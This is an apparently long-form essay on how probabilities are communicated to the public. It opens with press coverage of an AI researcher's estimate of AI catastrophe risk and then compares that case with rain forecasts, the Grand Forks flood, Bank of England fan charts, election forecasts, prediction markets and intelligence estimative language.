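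Research on health news suggests that journalists deserve only part of the blame they get when qualifications go missing. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner et al., 2014) compared British universities' press releases with the news stories that followed. When a release exaggerated a claim about cause and effect, 81% of the stories did too, compared with 18% when the release did not. The exaggerated releases gained little or no extra coverage. Something similar may have happened with Hubinger's post on X, although a post differs from a university press release. He left his view of present models out of the widely quoted post and put it in a later one. If he had put "by 2036" and "today's models are low risk" in the same sentence as the number, fewer people would have got the date or the present risk wrong.

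Reporters also get no follow-up story from a probability. A commentator who flatly predicts a crash can claim to have been right if one comes. If everyone is alive in September 2036, that will be consistent with Hubinger's estimate, and if everyone is dead, no one will be left to report it. His estimate can't receive a Brier score, because he gave only a lower bound of "over 10%". If humanity survives, a forecast of 11% would earn an excellent score of 0.01 and a forecast of 60% a poor one of 0.36, and his estimate covers both. Harford notes that forecasters can get round the problem by also forecasting smaller disasters, such as AI causing a thousand deaths, because people would be alive to check the results.

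### Whether to print such numbers

Some critics want researchers to stop giving probabilities of AI catastrophe, which implies that the press should stop reporting them. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that most people, including journalists, who hear "10%" from Anthropic's alignment lead assume it is an expert estimate. During the Covid pandemic, epidemiologists could compare earlier outbreaks and study populations, but nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one. Gold wants researchers to describe the dangers without the "made-up probability".

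Shendruk calls the figure "a hunch with a percent sign" and says that readers are being asked to trust a reputation instead of a method. She also thinks it distracts them from harms that AI is already causing, such as fraud with faked videos. She sees no benefit in combining estimates, because that only replaces many baseless numbers with one. This goes too far, because averaging cancels out errors that point in different directions. But it can't remove an error that all the experts share, and on a question without past cases nobody can tell how much of the error is shared.

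The critics' suspicion about motives is harder to settle. O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*, argues that apocalyptic claims feed the hype around AI and the industry's appetite for investment. Coxon had an answer, which he gave to Axios: he had left before any of his shares vested (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). Hubinger still worked for Anthropic and could not give that answer, though it is hard to see why a company would tell investors that its product may kill them. An estimate from outside forecasters would largely avoid this suspicion.

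Gold's remedy also has a drawback, as the City AM headline shows. Without the number, the claim is only that AI could "kill all humans", which is vaguer than Hubinger's warning but no milder.

The best reason to print the figure is that readers have an interest in knowing that Hubinger, who is in charge of this work, thinks the danger is that great, whether or not the estimate is accurate. Axios made roughly this case in a note to readers signed "Mike & Jim". They called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise" but thought that members of Congress in particular needed to know what the creators of AI believed. A journalist who accepts this argument should write "Hubinger believes", as the BBC did, rather than "there is a 10% chance". Readers also need the event, the date and at least one estimate from someone who disagrees.

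Even then, people may interpret the same number differently. In its article on the wider debate, Axios observed that inside an AI laboratory, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something unprecedented. Outside, it sounds like Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. A reader who understands percentages could still miss that an aircraft engineer's 10% would rest on tests and crash records, while Hubinger's doesn't.

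A probability can quickly alarm politicians when a well-placed insider states it in the middle of a scandal. Darren Jones, a former British Treasury minister, cited Hubinger when he wrote to the prime minister calling for an international treaty on AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders invited his colleagues to a briefing. But the figure gave them little help in choosing what to do. Scribner (2026), in *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario*, quotes Hubinger's 10% and then discusses slowing AI development, regulating it and restricting what AI systems can access. Neither Scribner nor Hubinger estimates how much any of these would reduce the probability.

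## Probabilities in weather forecasts and at the Bank of England

Weather forecasters and economists have published probabilities for decades, but the public has made more use of the weather forecasts. American forecasts have included a chance of rain since 1965, and many people use it to decide whether to take an umbrella. The Bank of England began charting its uncertainty about inflation in the 1990s. In 2024 an outside reviewer recommended scrapping the charts, partly because the public and the press gave them so little attention.

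### A 30% chance of rain

Rain forecasters get unusually good practice at estimating probabilities. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on a hundred days, it will seldom rain on fewer than 20 or more than 40 of them. A forecaster who sees rain on fifty of them will know within a year or so that her forecasts are too low. In the 1970s the meteorologist Allan Murphy and the statistician Robert Winkler compared American forecasters' rain probabilities with the weather that followed, and found them very well calibrated. Daily feedback probably explains much of this, although the forecasters also had computer models and long climate records to start from.

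The public understood the forecasts less well. *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues, 2005) describes a test that Murphy, Winkler and others gave to 79 residents of Eugene, Oregon, mostly students. About 39% knew that a 30% chance of rain applies to any one place in the forecast area, such as their own house, while 56% thought it was the chance of rain *somewhere* in the area. The respondents understood the percentage, but many were wrong about which event it referred to.

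In 2002 Gigerenzer and his colleagues asked 750 people in five cities whether a 30% chance of rain tomorrow means rain in 30% of the region, for 30% of the time, or on 30% of days like tomorrow. The last answer is right. Measurable rain follows similar weather conditions three times in ten.

| City | People asked | Rain probabilities in the mass media | Most popular answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 103 | Since 1965 | 30% of days |
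| Amsterdam | 117 | Since 1975 | 30% of the time |
| Berlin | 219 | Since the late 1980s | 30% of the time |
| Milan | 203 | Only on the internet | 30% of the time |
| Athens | 108 | None | 30% of the time |

About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose the right answer, while a fifth to a third of people in the European cities did. Europeans most often picked it as the least suitable of the three. A woman in Berlin thought the forecast meant that 30 of every 100 clouds would be black.

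The Dutch had been getting rain probabilities for 27 years, so long exposure clearly wasn't enough to teach people what they mean. Official explanations may have added to the confusion. The Dutch weather institute's website matched a 10–30% chance with rain "almost nowhere" and a 70–90% chance with rain in almost all regions, which teaches people the wrong reading. In Italy, a meteorologist told the researchers that journalists turned percentages into rain or no rain.

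The misreading seems to have done little harm, though. The researchers also asked people how high the chance of rain would have to be before they took an umbrella on an hour's errand. The average answer was 56% among those who understood the forecast, 54% among those who thought it referred to time and 51% among those who thought it referred to the region. The errand was hypothetical, but the answers suggest that people can use a probability sensibly without being able to define it. They have lived through many days with a 20% or 80% chance of rain and know roughly what to expect, but nobody can build up that kind of experience with a 10% chance of human extinction.

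Even within weather forecasting, rain was unusual in being forecast as a probability. According to the National Research Council's *Completing the Forecast* (2006), most American forecasts, public and private, still gave single values four decades after chance-of-rain forecasts were introduced nationwide. In the University of Washington's *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009), the psychologist Susan Joslyn points out that a forecaster who announces a high of 53 degrees may expect anything from 49 to 56. In 1997, the practice of giving single values led to disaster for one town.

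### Forty-nine feet at Grand Forks

The Red River separates Grand Forks, North Dakota, from East Grand Forks, Minnesota. In mid-February 1997, after a winter of record snow, the National Weather Service called the flood risk "severe", meaning that the river might match or pass its record. The Army Corps of Engineers asked for numbers, because engineers need a predicted height to decide how high to build. At the end of the month, according to the National Weather Service's timeline of the flood, forecasters said the river would peak at 47.5 feet with no more rain or snow, and at 49.0 feet with a normal amount. The Corps used the numerical forecast to obtain $8 million for early flood defences.

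The National Weather Service's *Service Delivery*, part of its official survey of the flood, reports that many users mistook the two heights for a minimum and a maximum. The higher figure was roughly a median. At East Grand Forks, the river had reached or passed it in six of the twelve years with such a forecast, so a town that thought 49 feet was the worst case had about an even chance of seeing something worse. Many residents found the figure reassuring because it was only 0.2 feet above the record set by the 1979 flood, which the town had survived.

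The two towns did leave some margin for error. The National Research Council's *Communicating Uncertainties in Weather and Climate Information* (2003) says they raised their dikes for a possible peak of 52 feet, while MPR News' *Flood forecasting is a complicated business* (2009) puts the levees at a little over 51 feet.

On 5 and 6 April a blizzard dropped the equivalent of one to three inches of rain. That was more than the "normal" amount assumed in the 49-foot forecast, but forecasters kept repeating 49 feet for another week while they measured the new snow. On 14 April they raised the forecast to 50 feet. Two days later the Corps alerted its crews to build the levees up to 54 feet, but the official forecast was still about 50. The forecast rose to 52 feet on the night of the 17th and to 54 on the evening of the 18th, by which time levees were failing on both sides of the river. Because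 the forecast rose in small steps, people kept trying to add one more foot to the levees until it was too late to save important buildings or higher neighbourhoods instead.

The river peaked at 54.35 feet. The flood drove most of the towns' 60,000 people from their homes. It killed nobody directly but did $3.6 billion of damage in and around the towns, according to the National Weather Service's *Executive Summary*. Someone spray-painted "49 feet my A--" on a ruined house, according to MPR News' *Lessons from the flood* (2007).

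Nate Silver, the election forecaster, tells this story in his book *The Signal and the Noise*. According to Chicago magazine, he estimated from the service's past errors that the river had about a 35% chance of topping the levees. He also wrote that forecasters hid their uncertainty because they feared the public would lose confidence in them. The official survey found instead that staff generally did attach qualifications. Both accounts may be partly right, since forecasters could have warned that the figure was uncertain without giving the size of a typical error.

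Silver's estimate can be used to roughly reconstruct the full set of probabilities that the town could have received. If forecast errors follow a bell curve centred on 49 feet, a 35% chance of passing 51 feet implies the following chances for other heights.

| Height of levee | Chance that the river rises higher |
|---|---|
| 49 feet | 50% |
| 51 feet | 35% |
| 52 feet | 28% |
| 54 feet | 17% |
| 56 feet | 9% |

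Raising the levees from 51 to 54 feet would have cut the chance of a flood by about 18 percentage points. With $3.6 billion at stake, that reduction would have been worth about $650 million on average. By 2009, governments had spent about $400 million on stronger defences for the two towns. The calculation is crude because levees can leak or burst before the water reaches the top. Three extra feet also would not have stopped the actual flood. But the calculation would have given officials in February a reason to build much higher, and householders a reason to buy flood insurance, which Silver says very few of them bought.

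The service couldn't easily have produced such a table from its own model. The National Weather Service's *Forecasting Methodology* says the Red River model ran only two cases, no further rain and normal rain, and didn't cover a wet spring. Forecasters were testing a probabilistic method that spring, but on the Des Moines River. By 2009 they were running the Red River model with the weather of every spring since 1949, which gave 57 possible peaks.

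Even 57 runs might have failed to show the danger in 1997, because they vary only the weather. Investigators attributed 2.8 feet of the forecast error to the river, mostly to the way water behaves in such a flat channel and partly to the bridges. Nobody had measured the river that high before, so forecasters had to extend their curve beyond past floods. A range based on all the service's past errors, like Silver's, would have been wider and reflected the uncertainty better, although those errors came from smaller floods.

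A range doesn't guarantee that people will prepare. In 2009 the Red River reached a record 40.8 feet at Fargo, upstream. MPR News' *Myriad factors led to off-base Fargo-Moorhead flood predictions* (2013) reports that the service had given this about a 5% chance, and that the crest still surprised the city. When the 1997 survey team asked users what they wanted, some asked for a single best estimate and others for a full set of probabilities. Some wanted a range only if it was narrow, and some said they would use only its highest value.

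The National Weather Service responded to its embarrassment by publishing more probabilities. Its *Probabilistic Hydrologic Outlook* (2022), issued from Grand Forks, put the chance of major flooding at Pembina, further down the river, above 65%. Publishing a single figure had left the Grand Forks forecasters exposed, contrary to the common assumption that officials protect themselves by avoiding probabilities. They would have been harder to ridicule if they had published a 35% chance of disaster in February.

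### The Bank of England's fan charts

The Bank of England sets British interest rates to keep inflation near 2%. Rates take a long time to affect prices, so the nine members of its Monetary Policy Committee need a view of the economy up to three years ahead. They publish a forecast every quarter. In 1996 the Bank began to surround its inflation forecast with shaded bands that widen towards the future like a fan. *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024) gives the date as 1992. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, wrote this review at the Bank's invitation after inflation had risen far above its forecasts.

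Inflation should stay within the narrow band around the centre about 30% of the time, and within the whole fan 90% of the time. Staff first set the fan's width using the Bank's forecast errors since 2004, giving less weight to those from 2020. Larger errors make the fan wider. Committee members can then adjust the fan. They rarely change its width, but more often make it lopsided. Suppose they give a 20% chance to inflation of 1%, a 50% chance to 2% and a 30% chance to 4%. The most likely rate is 2%, but the average is 2.4%, so the fan should stretch further upwards than downwards.

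Bernanke found little data or analysis behind these adjustments and thought they gave a false sense of precision. The committee also adjusted the fans for inflation, growth and unemployment without systematically linking them, although a shock to one would affect the others. Linking them properly would take hundreds of simulations for each forecast, which he considered impractical. The fans also drew on a short record of errors, which by 2024 covered fewer than seven separate three-year periods since 2004, one of which included a pandemic.

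The fans also surround a forecast that the committee may not believe. The Bank assumes that interest rates will follow the path financial markets expect and that the government will do only what it has announced. In February 2021 it therefore assumed that the government's wage subsidies would soon end and forecast high unemployment, although almost everyone expected an extension. The 90% probability attached to a band around that forecast applies only if the Bank's assumptions hold, and they may well be false.

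Most of the journalists and market participants whom Bernanke's team interviewed saw little value in the charts, and the media rarely showed them. Bernanke recommended dropping the charts. He wanted the Bank instead to publish its record of past forecast errors, describe the main risks in words, and add scenarios with figures for how the economy would change under different assumptions. One scenario might show inflation if energy prices jumped, and another might show it if the Bank kept interest rates higher for longer.

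Bernanke's best argument for scenarios is that the Bank's committee, to choose between two interest rates, needs to compare what inflation would do under each. A single forecast can't supply that comparison, even with carefully drawn uncertainty bands. The scenarios in official papers on AI are quite different, because they don't include estimates of what a policy would change.

Coroneo (2025) replies in *Forecasting for monetary policy* that the Bank needs both scenarios and probabilities. A scenario can show how much damage an oil shock would do, but a committee deciding whether to insure against it also needs to know how likely it is. Whoever chooses which scenarios to publish may also leave out the one that matters. She points to newer statistical methods that estimate the whole range of outcomes with less guesswork. The Bank's recent errors were large, but her tests found that its inflation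 forecasts had clearly beaten simple statistical benchmarks and been about as accurate as those of professional forecasters.

Coroneo has the better argument on probabilities. Bernanke objects mostly to the committee's hand adjustments, and the Bank could drop those and keep the rest. His own proposal would partly do this, since readers could work out rough probabilities from the published record of past errors. Describing the remaining risks in words has the same problem as "low" and "very low" in AI companies' reports. The Bank has since moved closer to Bernanke's position on scenarios. Its quarterly report of May 2025 included two alongside the main forecast, one with weaker demand and one with more persistent inflation, both with figures.

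### A range of £300 billion

Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which makes the government's official economic and budget forecasts, also publishes fan charts. Its *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) calls the OBR's analysis of risks "at least as important" to policymakers as the central forecast. The central forecast can be far off. In March 2024 the OBR forecast that the government would borrow £87 billion in the coming financial year, and the government borrowed £152 billion. Much of the gap came from persistent inflation, high interest rates and a large increase in spending that autumn. The OBR could not have included the spending increase, because the law requires it to assume that the government will stick to its stated policies.

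Politicians and journalists concentrate on the central figure even when forecasters publish a range. The Labour MP MacNae (2025), in *The OBR is always wrong*, complains about the reaction to the Office for Budget Responsibility's spring 2025 forecast. Headlines announced that a £9.9 billion surplus expected for 2029–30 had become a £4.1 billion deficit, and the government changed its welfare policy in response. MacNae reads the OBR's own chart as showing an 80% chance that the result would fall between a surplus of 4% of GDP and a deficit of 4.6%, a range of nearly £300 billion.

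If the possible results follow a bell curve of that width, the chance of a surplus had fallen from about 53% to about 49%. The change is small, but the OBR has to judge whether the government is more likely than not to meet its own borrowing rules, so crossing 50% turns a pass into a fail. Ministers can understand the chart and still react to the central figure, because the rule makes one point on the chart matter far more than the rest. MacNae wants the press to report ranges and politicians to stop chasing a precise number, but politicians are unlikely to stop while the rule stays as it is.

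### Feedback, costs and users

Case histories like these offer possible reasons why some probabilities come into use, but they can't isolate a cause. Rain forecasts may have succeeded because they cover one day instead of three years, because people can see the weather from the window, or because the forecasts come free with a bulletin people already watch. Even at Grand Forks, where one agency changed its methods after a disaster, the levees and the residents' fear of floods changed as well. The table compares the cases on three conditions that plausibly matter, and adds two kinds of AI forecast.

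| Forecast | When forecasters learn the outcome | Cost of acting | Who acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain tomorrow | Every day | Small and familiar | Millions of people |
| Red River's spring peak | Once a year | Engineers can estimate it | Officials and householders |
| UK inflation | Every quarter, up to three years late | Depends on how the economy reacts | Mainly the committee that made the forecast |
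| AI test scores | Within months or a few years | Seldom specified | Seldom specified |
| AI catastrophe | Possibly never | Disputed | Governments and AI developers |

Forecasts of AI test scores come closest to meeting the condition on feedback, because researchers can ask dozens of such questions a year and score the answers. But AI changes so quickly that forecasters may, like the Red River hydrologists, end up extending a curve beyond anything they have measured. The experts who underestimated progress on FrontierMath, the hard mathematics test, made this kind of error. A sensible response would be to publish ranges based on past errors and then widen them, but forecasts of AI catastrophe have no past errors to start from.

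For both kinds of AI forecast, it is hard to weigh the cost of acting against the benefit. An engineer at Grand Forks could say what another foot of levee would cost and which floods it would hold back. An AI company can work out the price of better security or a month's delay, but nobody can say with similar confidence how much either would reduce the chance of a catastrophe. The Bank of England has a milder version of this problem. Its economists disagree about how strongly interest rates affect inflation, but they can revise their estimates after each change in rates.

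AI forecasts could have many more users than they do. Suppose a forecaster gave a 60% chance that AI would do most bookkeeping by 2029. A college deciding how many bookkeepers to train could use that number much as a builder uses the chance of rain, because it knows roughly what it would lose by training too many or too few. A probability of extinction from AI has far fewer users, because hardly anyone outside governments and AI companies can do much about the risk.

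A forecast may be biased when the people who make it also use it. Bernanke heard several times at the Bank that its forecast might be a "joint product" with the interest-rate decision, made partly to justify what the committee had chosen. AI companies are in a similar position when they estimate, under the EU's code of practice, how soon their models will become dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. A company may prefer a late date because an early one would oblige it to start spending sooner. Regulators could look for this bias by comparing each company's dates with what happened, much as the law requires the OBR to check its own forecasts every year.

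## Election forecasts and prediction markets in the news

The press reports probabilities more readily for elections than for almost anything else. In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) found more than 9,800 articles that covered probabilistic forecasts in the last 14 weeks of the 2016 US presidential campaign. Cable news channels mentioned the candidates' chances about 16 times a day. All the well-known forecasts favoured Hillary Clinton, but Donald Trump won. News organisations kept publishing election probabilities, although by 2026 many of these figures came from betting exchanges.

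### From polls to a chance of winning

A polling aggregator combines many polls into one estimate of each candidate's support. To forecast a presidential race, it typically averages the polls in each state, estimates how far those averages might be from the result, and simulates the election thousands of times with errors of that size. If a candidate wins 7,100 of 10,000 simulations, the forecast gives that candidate a 71% chance of winning.

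A small change in a forecast's inputs can shift the probability of winning by several points. *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts* (Gelman, Hullman and colleagues, 2020) gives a simplified example from that year's presidential race. Suppose Joe Biden's forecast share of the two-party vote is 54%, with a typical error of two points, and he needs 51.7% to win the Electoral College. If the errors follow a bell curve, his chance of winning is about 87%. Lowering his forecast share by half a point reduces that chance to about 82%, and no poll can measure opinion to within half a point.

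Averaging polls mostly cancels out errors that differ from poll to poll, but not an error that all the polls share. Suppose a candidate has an 80% chance in each of three states and needs to win only one. If the polling errors are independent across states, she loses all three 0.8% of the time. If all three states always vote the same way, she loses all three 20% of the time.

Sam Wang, a Princeton neuroscientist, ran the forecasting site Princeton Election Consortium. In *Final Projections 2016* (Wang, 2016), he put Clinton's lead at 2.2 points, meaning the race would be tied if polls everywhere overstated her lead by that much. His forecast then depended on one guess, the typical size of a shared polling error. The table applies his formula, a bell curve with extra weight on large errors, to several possible sizes.

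| Typical shared error | Clinton's chance with a 2.2-point lead |
|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 99% |
| 1.1 points | 93% |
| 2 points | 82% |
| 4 points | 69% |

Wang's site gave Clinton a 99% chance of winning. Two days before the election, Wang (2016) accepted in *All estimates point toward HRC>50% probability. What determines the exact number?* that 1.1 points was a more reasonable error to assume. He didn't change the site's calculation because he thought it improper to do so that late, but his final post gave 93%. He later wrote for the Princeton Election Consortium that Nate Silver's site FiveThirtyEight had a very similar lead for Clinton but assumed an error of about four points. That difference in assumed error is enough to explain most of the gap between the two forecasts.

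Wang looked at the last few presidential elections, in which his method had missed by less than a point on average. FiveThirtyEight used polling errors going back to 1972. It also allowed for the 12% of voters who were undecided or backing minor candidates, up from 3% in 2012. The polls overstated Clinton's margin by four points in Michigan, five in Pennsylvania and six in Wisconsin, and she lost all three states and the presidency.

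### The wrong side of 50%

The Independent reported that FiveThirtyEight's final forecast gave Clinton a 71.4% chance of winning. The New York Times (2016) gave her 85% and compared her chance of losing with a professional kicker's chance of missing a 37-yard field goal. HuffPost's *HUFFPOLLSTER* (2016) gave her 98.2% and said Trump had "essentially no path" to victory. The Brier scores below are for this one event, and lower is better.

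| Forecaster | Clinton's chance | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| FiveThirtyEight | 71% | 0.51 |
| The New York Times | 85% | 0.72 |
| HuffPost | 98.2% | 0.96 |
| Princeton Election Consortium, site | 99% | 0.98 |
| Wang, final post | 93% | 0.86 |

Many commentators did not distinguish between these forecasts. Quanta Magazine (2016) wrote that Trump had "made a mockery" of all the modellers' predictions, and the Harvard Gazette (2017) recalled pundits proclaiming "the death of data". More than eight years later, Gay's *Disney Pulls Plug On FiveThirtyEight Amid Broader ABC News Cuts* still listed the 71.4% forecast among the site's "misses".

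It is a mistake to judge a forecast by which side of 50% it fell on. Doing so treats 51% and 99% as the same prediction, and counts both as wrong if the event doesn't happen. A well-calibrated forecaster who gives many candidates a 71% chance of winning should see about 29% of them lose.

FiveThirtyEight gave Trump about 29 times the chance of winning that the 99% forecast did, so his victory is a good reason to distrust the 99% forecast. FiveThirtyEight gave him only about twice the chance that The New York Times did, so his victory is weak evidence for preferring one of those two forecasts to the other. Wang accepted the criticism, writing in the Princeton Election Consortium's *Looking ahead* that he had underestimated the shared error by a factor of five.

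BuzzFeed News' *Grading The 2016 Election Forecasts* (2016) shows that counting correct calls can be misleading. Wang picked the winner in 46 states and the District of Columbia, one state more than FiveThirtyEight, but FiveThirtyEight had the best Brier score across the states. Wang's extra state was North Carolina, where his own final post put Clinton a point ahead using a different selection of polls. A forecast by a 16-year-old and his statistics teacher, which gave Trump an 18% chance, also scored fairly well.

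Finding out which election forecaster is most accurate would take a very long time. In *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) calculate that a forecaster who names the right winner 75% of the time would need 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of a better record than a pundit tossing a coin. Distinguishing a perfectly calibrated forecaster who is right 89% of the time from a rival who is right 85% of the time would take 2,588 years. Results from the 50 states add less information than 50 independent elections would, because forecast errors are correlated across states.

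The statistician Andrew Gelman objected in a blog post, *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024), that forecasters also predict margins, which carry more information than wins and losses. He is right, and repeatedly missing margins by eight points would expose a poor forecaster in less than a century. But a probability like 99% depends on how often very large errors occur, and a handful of elections includes few of them. Newspapers printed the probabilities anyway, so a thin track record can't by itself explain why they seldom print pooled forecasts about AI.

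### What voters make of a win probability

Westwood and colleagues suspected that win probabilities were also changing elections by convincing people the race was over. They showed 4,151 Americans a projection for an imaginary Senate race in which one candidate shared the participant's views. Some participants saw that candidate's expected vote share, some saw the chance of winning, and some saw both. The figures came from the same simulated polls, so a 55% vote share and an 87% chance of winning described the same race.

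| What people saw | Vote share they expected | Chance of winning they gave |
|---|---|---|
| 55% of the vote | 56.5% | 59.6% |
| 87% chance of winning | 64.6% | 69.9% |

People who saw a candidate's win probability expected a landslide, while those who saw the vote share thought the race was close to even. Some people confused the two numbers. Of those who saw only a win probability, 8.6% reported roughly that figure as the vote share, while 0.6% of those who saw a vote share made the reverse mistake. Showing both numbers cut this confusion to 2.1%, but made estimates of the candidate's chance of winning less accurate than showing the probability alone.

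The survey found little effect on people's intention to vote. About 93% said they would vote, whatever they had seen. After adjusting for party and past voting, Westwood and colleagues found that intention to vote fell slightly when the probabilities were more extreme, but they call this finding exploratory.

The researchers also ran a game in which voting cost money, because saying that you will vote costs nothing. Each of 1,171 players started with $15 and joined one of two teams for each of five rounds. A player could pay $1 to vote, which raised the team's chance of winning. Players then gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it didn't. Before deciding, they saw a vote share and a win probability, both set at random. Compared with a win probability of 50%, a probability of 70% lowered voting by 3.4 percentage points, and one of 90% lowered it by 6.9. The vote share had no detectable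 effect, though it only ranged from 40% to 60%, which made an effect harder to detect.

The paper started a loud argument, which Gelman reviewed in *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020). Silver said that the paper should never have been published, because its subjects were *under*confident when they saw probabilities. Gelman couldn't find the evidence for this, but it is there, since people who were told that a candidate had an 87% chance of winning put the chance at about 70%. Silver was right about how people judged the chance of winning, but the same people also expected far too wide a margin, as Westwood and colleagues said. The survey can't show which of these beliefs keeps voters at home.

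Oleg Urminsky, who had run similar experiments with Lucy Shen, agreed that probabilities lead people to overestimate the margin but found no significant effect on voting intentions among 854 people. He added that the misreading is worst in lopsided races, where a great many people would have to abstain to change the winner. That is reassuring only if the forecast is right, and the 2016 forecasts were lopsided even though the election was close, with Clinton losing Michigan by 0.2 points. Gelman concluded that he didn't know the effect on turnout, which seems fair given that nobody had measured votes in a real election.

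Better maths teaching might not help much. Players who did well on a test of probability responded to the odds in the same way as everyone else. Even a voter who understands that her candidate has a 95% chance of winning has less reason to queue for an hour to vote.

Gelman and Wang would both rather give the public a lead and a margin of error than a probability of winning. Gelman points out that a forecast of 52% of the vote, with a standard error of two points, sounds like a tie but means an 84% chance of winning. Their approach would keep people from mistaking a likely win for a landslide, but the table suggests that it would leave them far too unsure who is ahead.

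Overconfidence about the 2016 election may have affected government decisions as well as turnout. Westwood and colleagues cite reports that the Obama administration responded mildly to Russian interference partly because it expected Clinton to win. James Comey, the FBI director, said he had been certain of her victory when he told Congress he was reopening the investigation into her emails. Neither account shows that anyone relied on a published forecast. Still, an official who took seriously a 29% chance of a Trump presidency would have planned for one.

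### From forecasting models to betting odds

ABC News, which had owned FiveThirtyEight since 2018, closed it in March 2025 and laid off its 15 remaining staff. Status reported that the network's president gave them no reason. The layoffs were among about 200 job cuts across the company (Baragona and Liddell, 2025, *ABC News staffers ‘crying and upset’ amid sweeping layoffs*), so the closure is poor evidence that editors had lost faith in probabilistic forecasts. Silver had already left and, according to CJR's *Super Model* (2025), was still publishing on his own site.

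Prediction markets soon became another source of numbers for newsrooms. CNN and CNBC announced agreements with the exchange Kalshi in December 2025 to use its odds in their coverage. Dow Jones, which publishes *The Wall Street Journal*, announced a similar agreement with Kalshi's rival Polymarket in January 2026. For the midterm elections that November, CBS News told viewers in *The hottest midterm races on Kalshi* (2026) that Kalshi was "sponsoring the use of its prediction market data" in the network's coverage.

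A newsroom has to pay staff to run a forecasting model, while an exchange will pay to have its prices on air because viewers who see the odds may open an account and bet. Editors who worry about looking foolish can also attribute the number to "traders". These incentives could put many probabilities into the news without making anyone better at interpreting them.

On 1 November 2026, Kalshi's prices gave the Democrats a 69% chance of taking the Senate and a 92% chance of taking the House, while Polymarket's gave them 72% and 94% (Croucher, 2026, *Midterm polls, prediction markets ride "blue wave" to death or glory*). Political scientists told Croucher that the markets largely reflected the polls, so agreement between markets and polls was weaker confirmation than it looked.

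Headline writers paid less attention to the remaining 30%. The next day, Verbalaitis (2026) made the odds the story in *Prediction Markets Forecast Trump’s Worst Nightmare*. Grigera Naón (2026) was more careful, citing recent surprises as a reason for caution in *Kalshi’s midterm trading tops $1.4 billion*. Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Keep Whiffing On Elections* (2026) quoted *The Wall Street Journal* on upsets that year in Brazil, Serbia and Wisconsin. On election night, Austin's (2026) headline, *Senate Basically a Done Deal, Prediction Markets Say*, presented a market price as a near certainty.

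The verdicts afterwards repeated the mistake of 2016, this time mostly in the forecasters' favour. Reuters' *Prediction markets get Democratic win right, with a few surprises* (2026) credited the markets with a correct call. Williams (2026), in *Prediction markets vs. polls*, wrote that the markets had largely beaten late polls at identifying winners in several key races. Fraser (2026), in *What prediction markets told us about the midterm election*, reported experts' complaints that the markets had missed historic upsets. But good odds imply some upsets. If 30 favourites each have a 90% chance of winning, about three should lose, and the chance that they all win is only about 4% if the races are independent.

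*The New York Times*, quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026), compared the markets with forecasts based on polls and other indicators. The markets did no better than the forecasts for most of the campaign, but they did better close to election day, when the polls were out of date.

### Bets on the news

Betting on an event gives people a reason to find out what will happen, and some bet using confidential information from their jobs. In January 2026 a Polymarket account made more than $400,000 by betting that Nicolás Maduro would lose power in Venezuela, shortly before American forces captured him. Some economists tolerate trading on secrets because it can make prices more accurate. But it also takes money from people who bet without the secret, and a newsroom that reports a sudden jump in the price may be broadcasting a leak it hasn't checked.

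Bettors can also try to change the record of what happened. In March 2026 Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of *The Times of Israel*, reported that an Iranian missile had landed in open ground near Beit Shemesh. Polymarket users had bet on whether Iran would strike Israel that day, and an intercepted missile didn't count. Some who stood to lose pressed Fabian to write that only debris from an interception had fallen, and he received death threats. The market's resolution criteria had in effect made a bet worth millions of dollars depend on one reporter's account. A market on any disputed event with few witnesses, such as a serious AI accident inside a company, could put a reporter in the same position.

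Traders on the exchanges can bet on which company's AI model will top a public leaderboard at the end of the month, or on whether OpenAI will announce by some date that it has achieved human-level AI. These questions are easy to settle, but the answers are of limited use to a government, because the leaderboard ranks models by which answers users prefer, and a company can announce a breakthrough early, late or never. The bets are also tempting for insiders, since hundreds of employees may know a release date in advance. OpenAI dismissed an employee in early 2026 for using confidential information on prediction markets.

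Reporters covering the danger from AI have rarely used such odds, and have mostly reported Evan Hubinger's estimate of extinction risk alongside those of other insiders.

A prediction market couldn't have given reporters a useful probability of extinction. A contract that pays $1 if humanity dies out would trade near zero however great the danger, because its owner would not be alive to collect. Prices can also mislead for survivable events when the payout is years away. Suppose a contract on some AI disaster by 2036 trades at 12 cents, and a trader is certain that the disaster won't happen. She can bet against it for 88 cents and collect $1 in ten years, a return of about 1.3% a year. Unless the exchange pays interest on her stake, she would earn more in a savings account, so the price would stay at 12 cents even though she knows it is too high.

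## Words and numbers in intelligence estimates

Intelligence agencies mostly describe the chance of an event as "likely" or "unlikely", while newsrooms quote the odds on a Senate race to the nearest percentage point. Some agency staff have tried to change this since the 1950s. They eventually persuaded the agencies to define the words officially, but never to switch permanently to numbers.

### A serious possibility

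In March 1951 American intelligence agencies issued an estimate of whether the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia that year. They wrote that an attack "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that approved the wording, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a few days after the estimate appeared, the head of policy planning at the State Department asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the official, whose staff had assumed much lower odds.

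Kent then asked the other board members what they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. The disagreement troubled him more than the State Department's misreading. The board had edited the text together and approved it without noticing that some members expected an invasion and others didn't. It was the office's 29th estimate, and he wondered how many of the others the board had approved with the same unnoticed disagreement.

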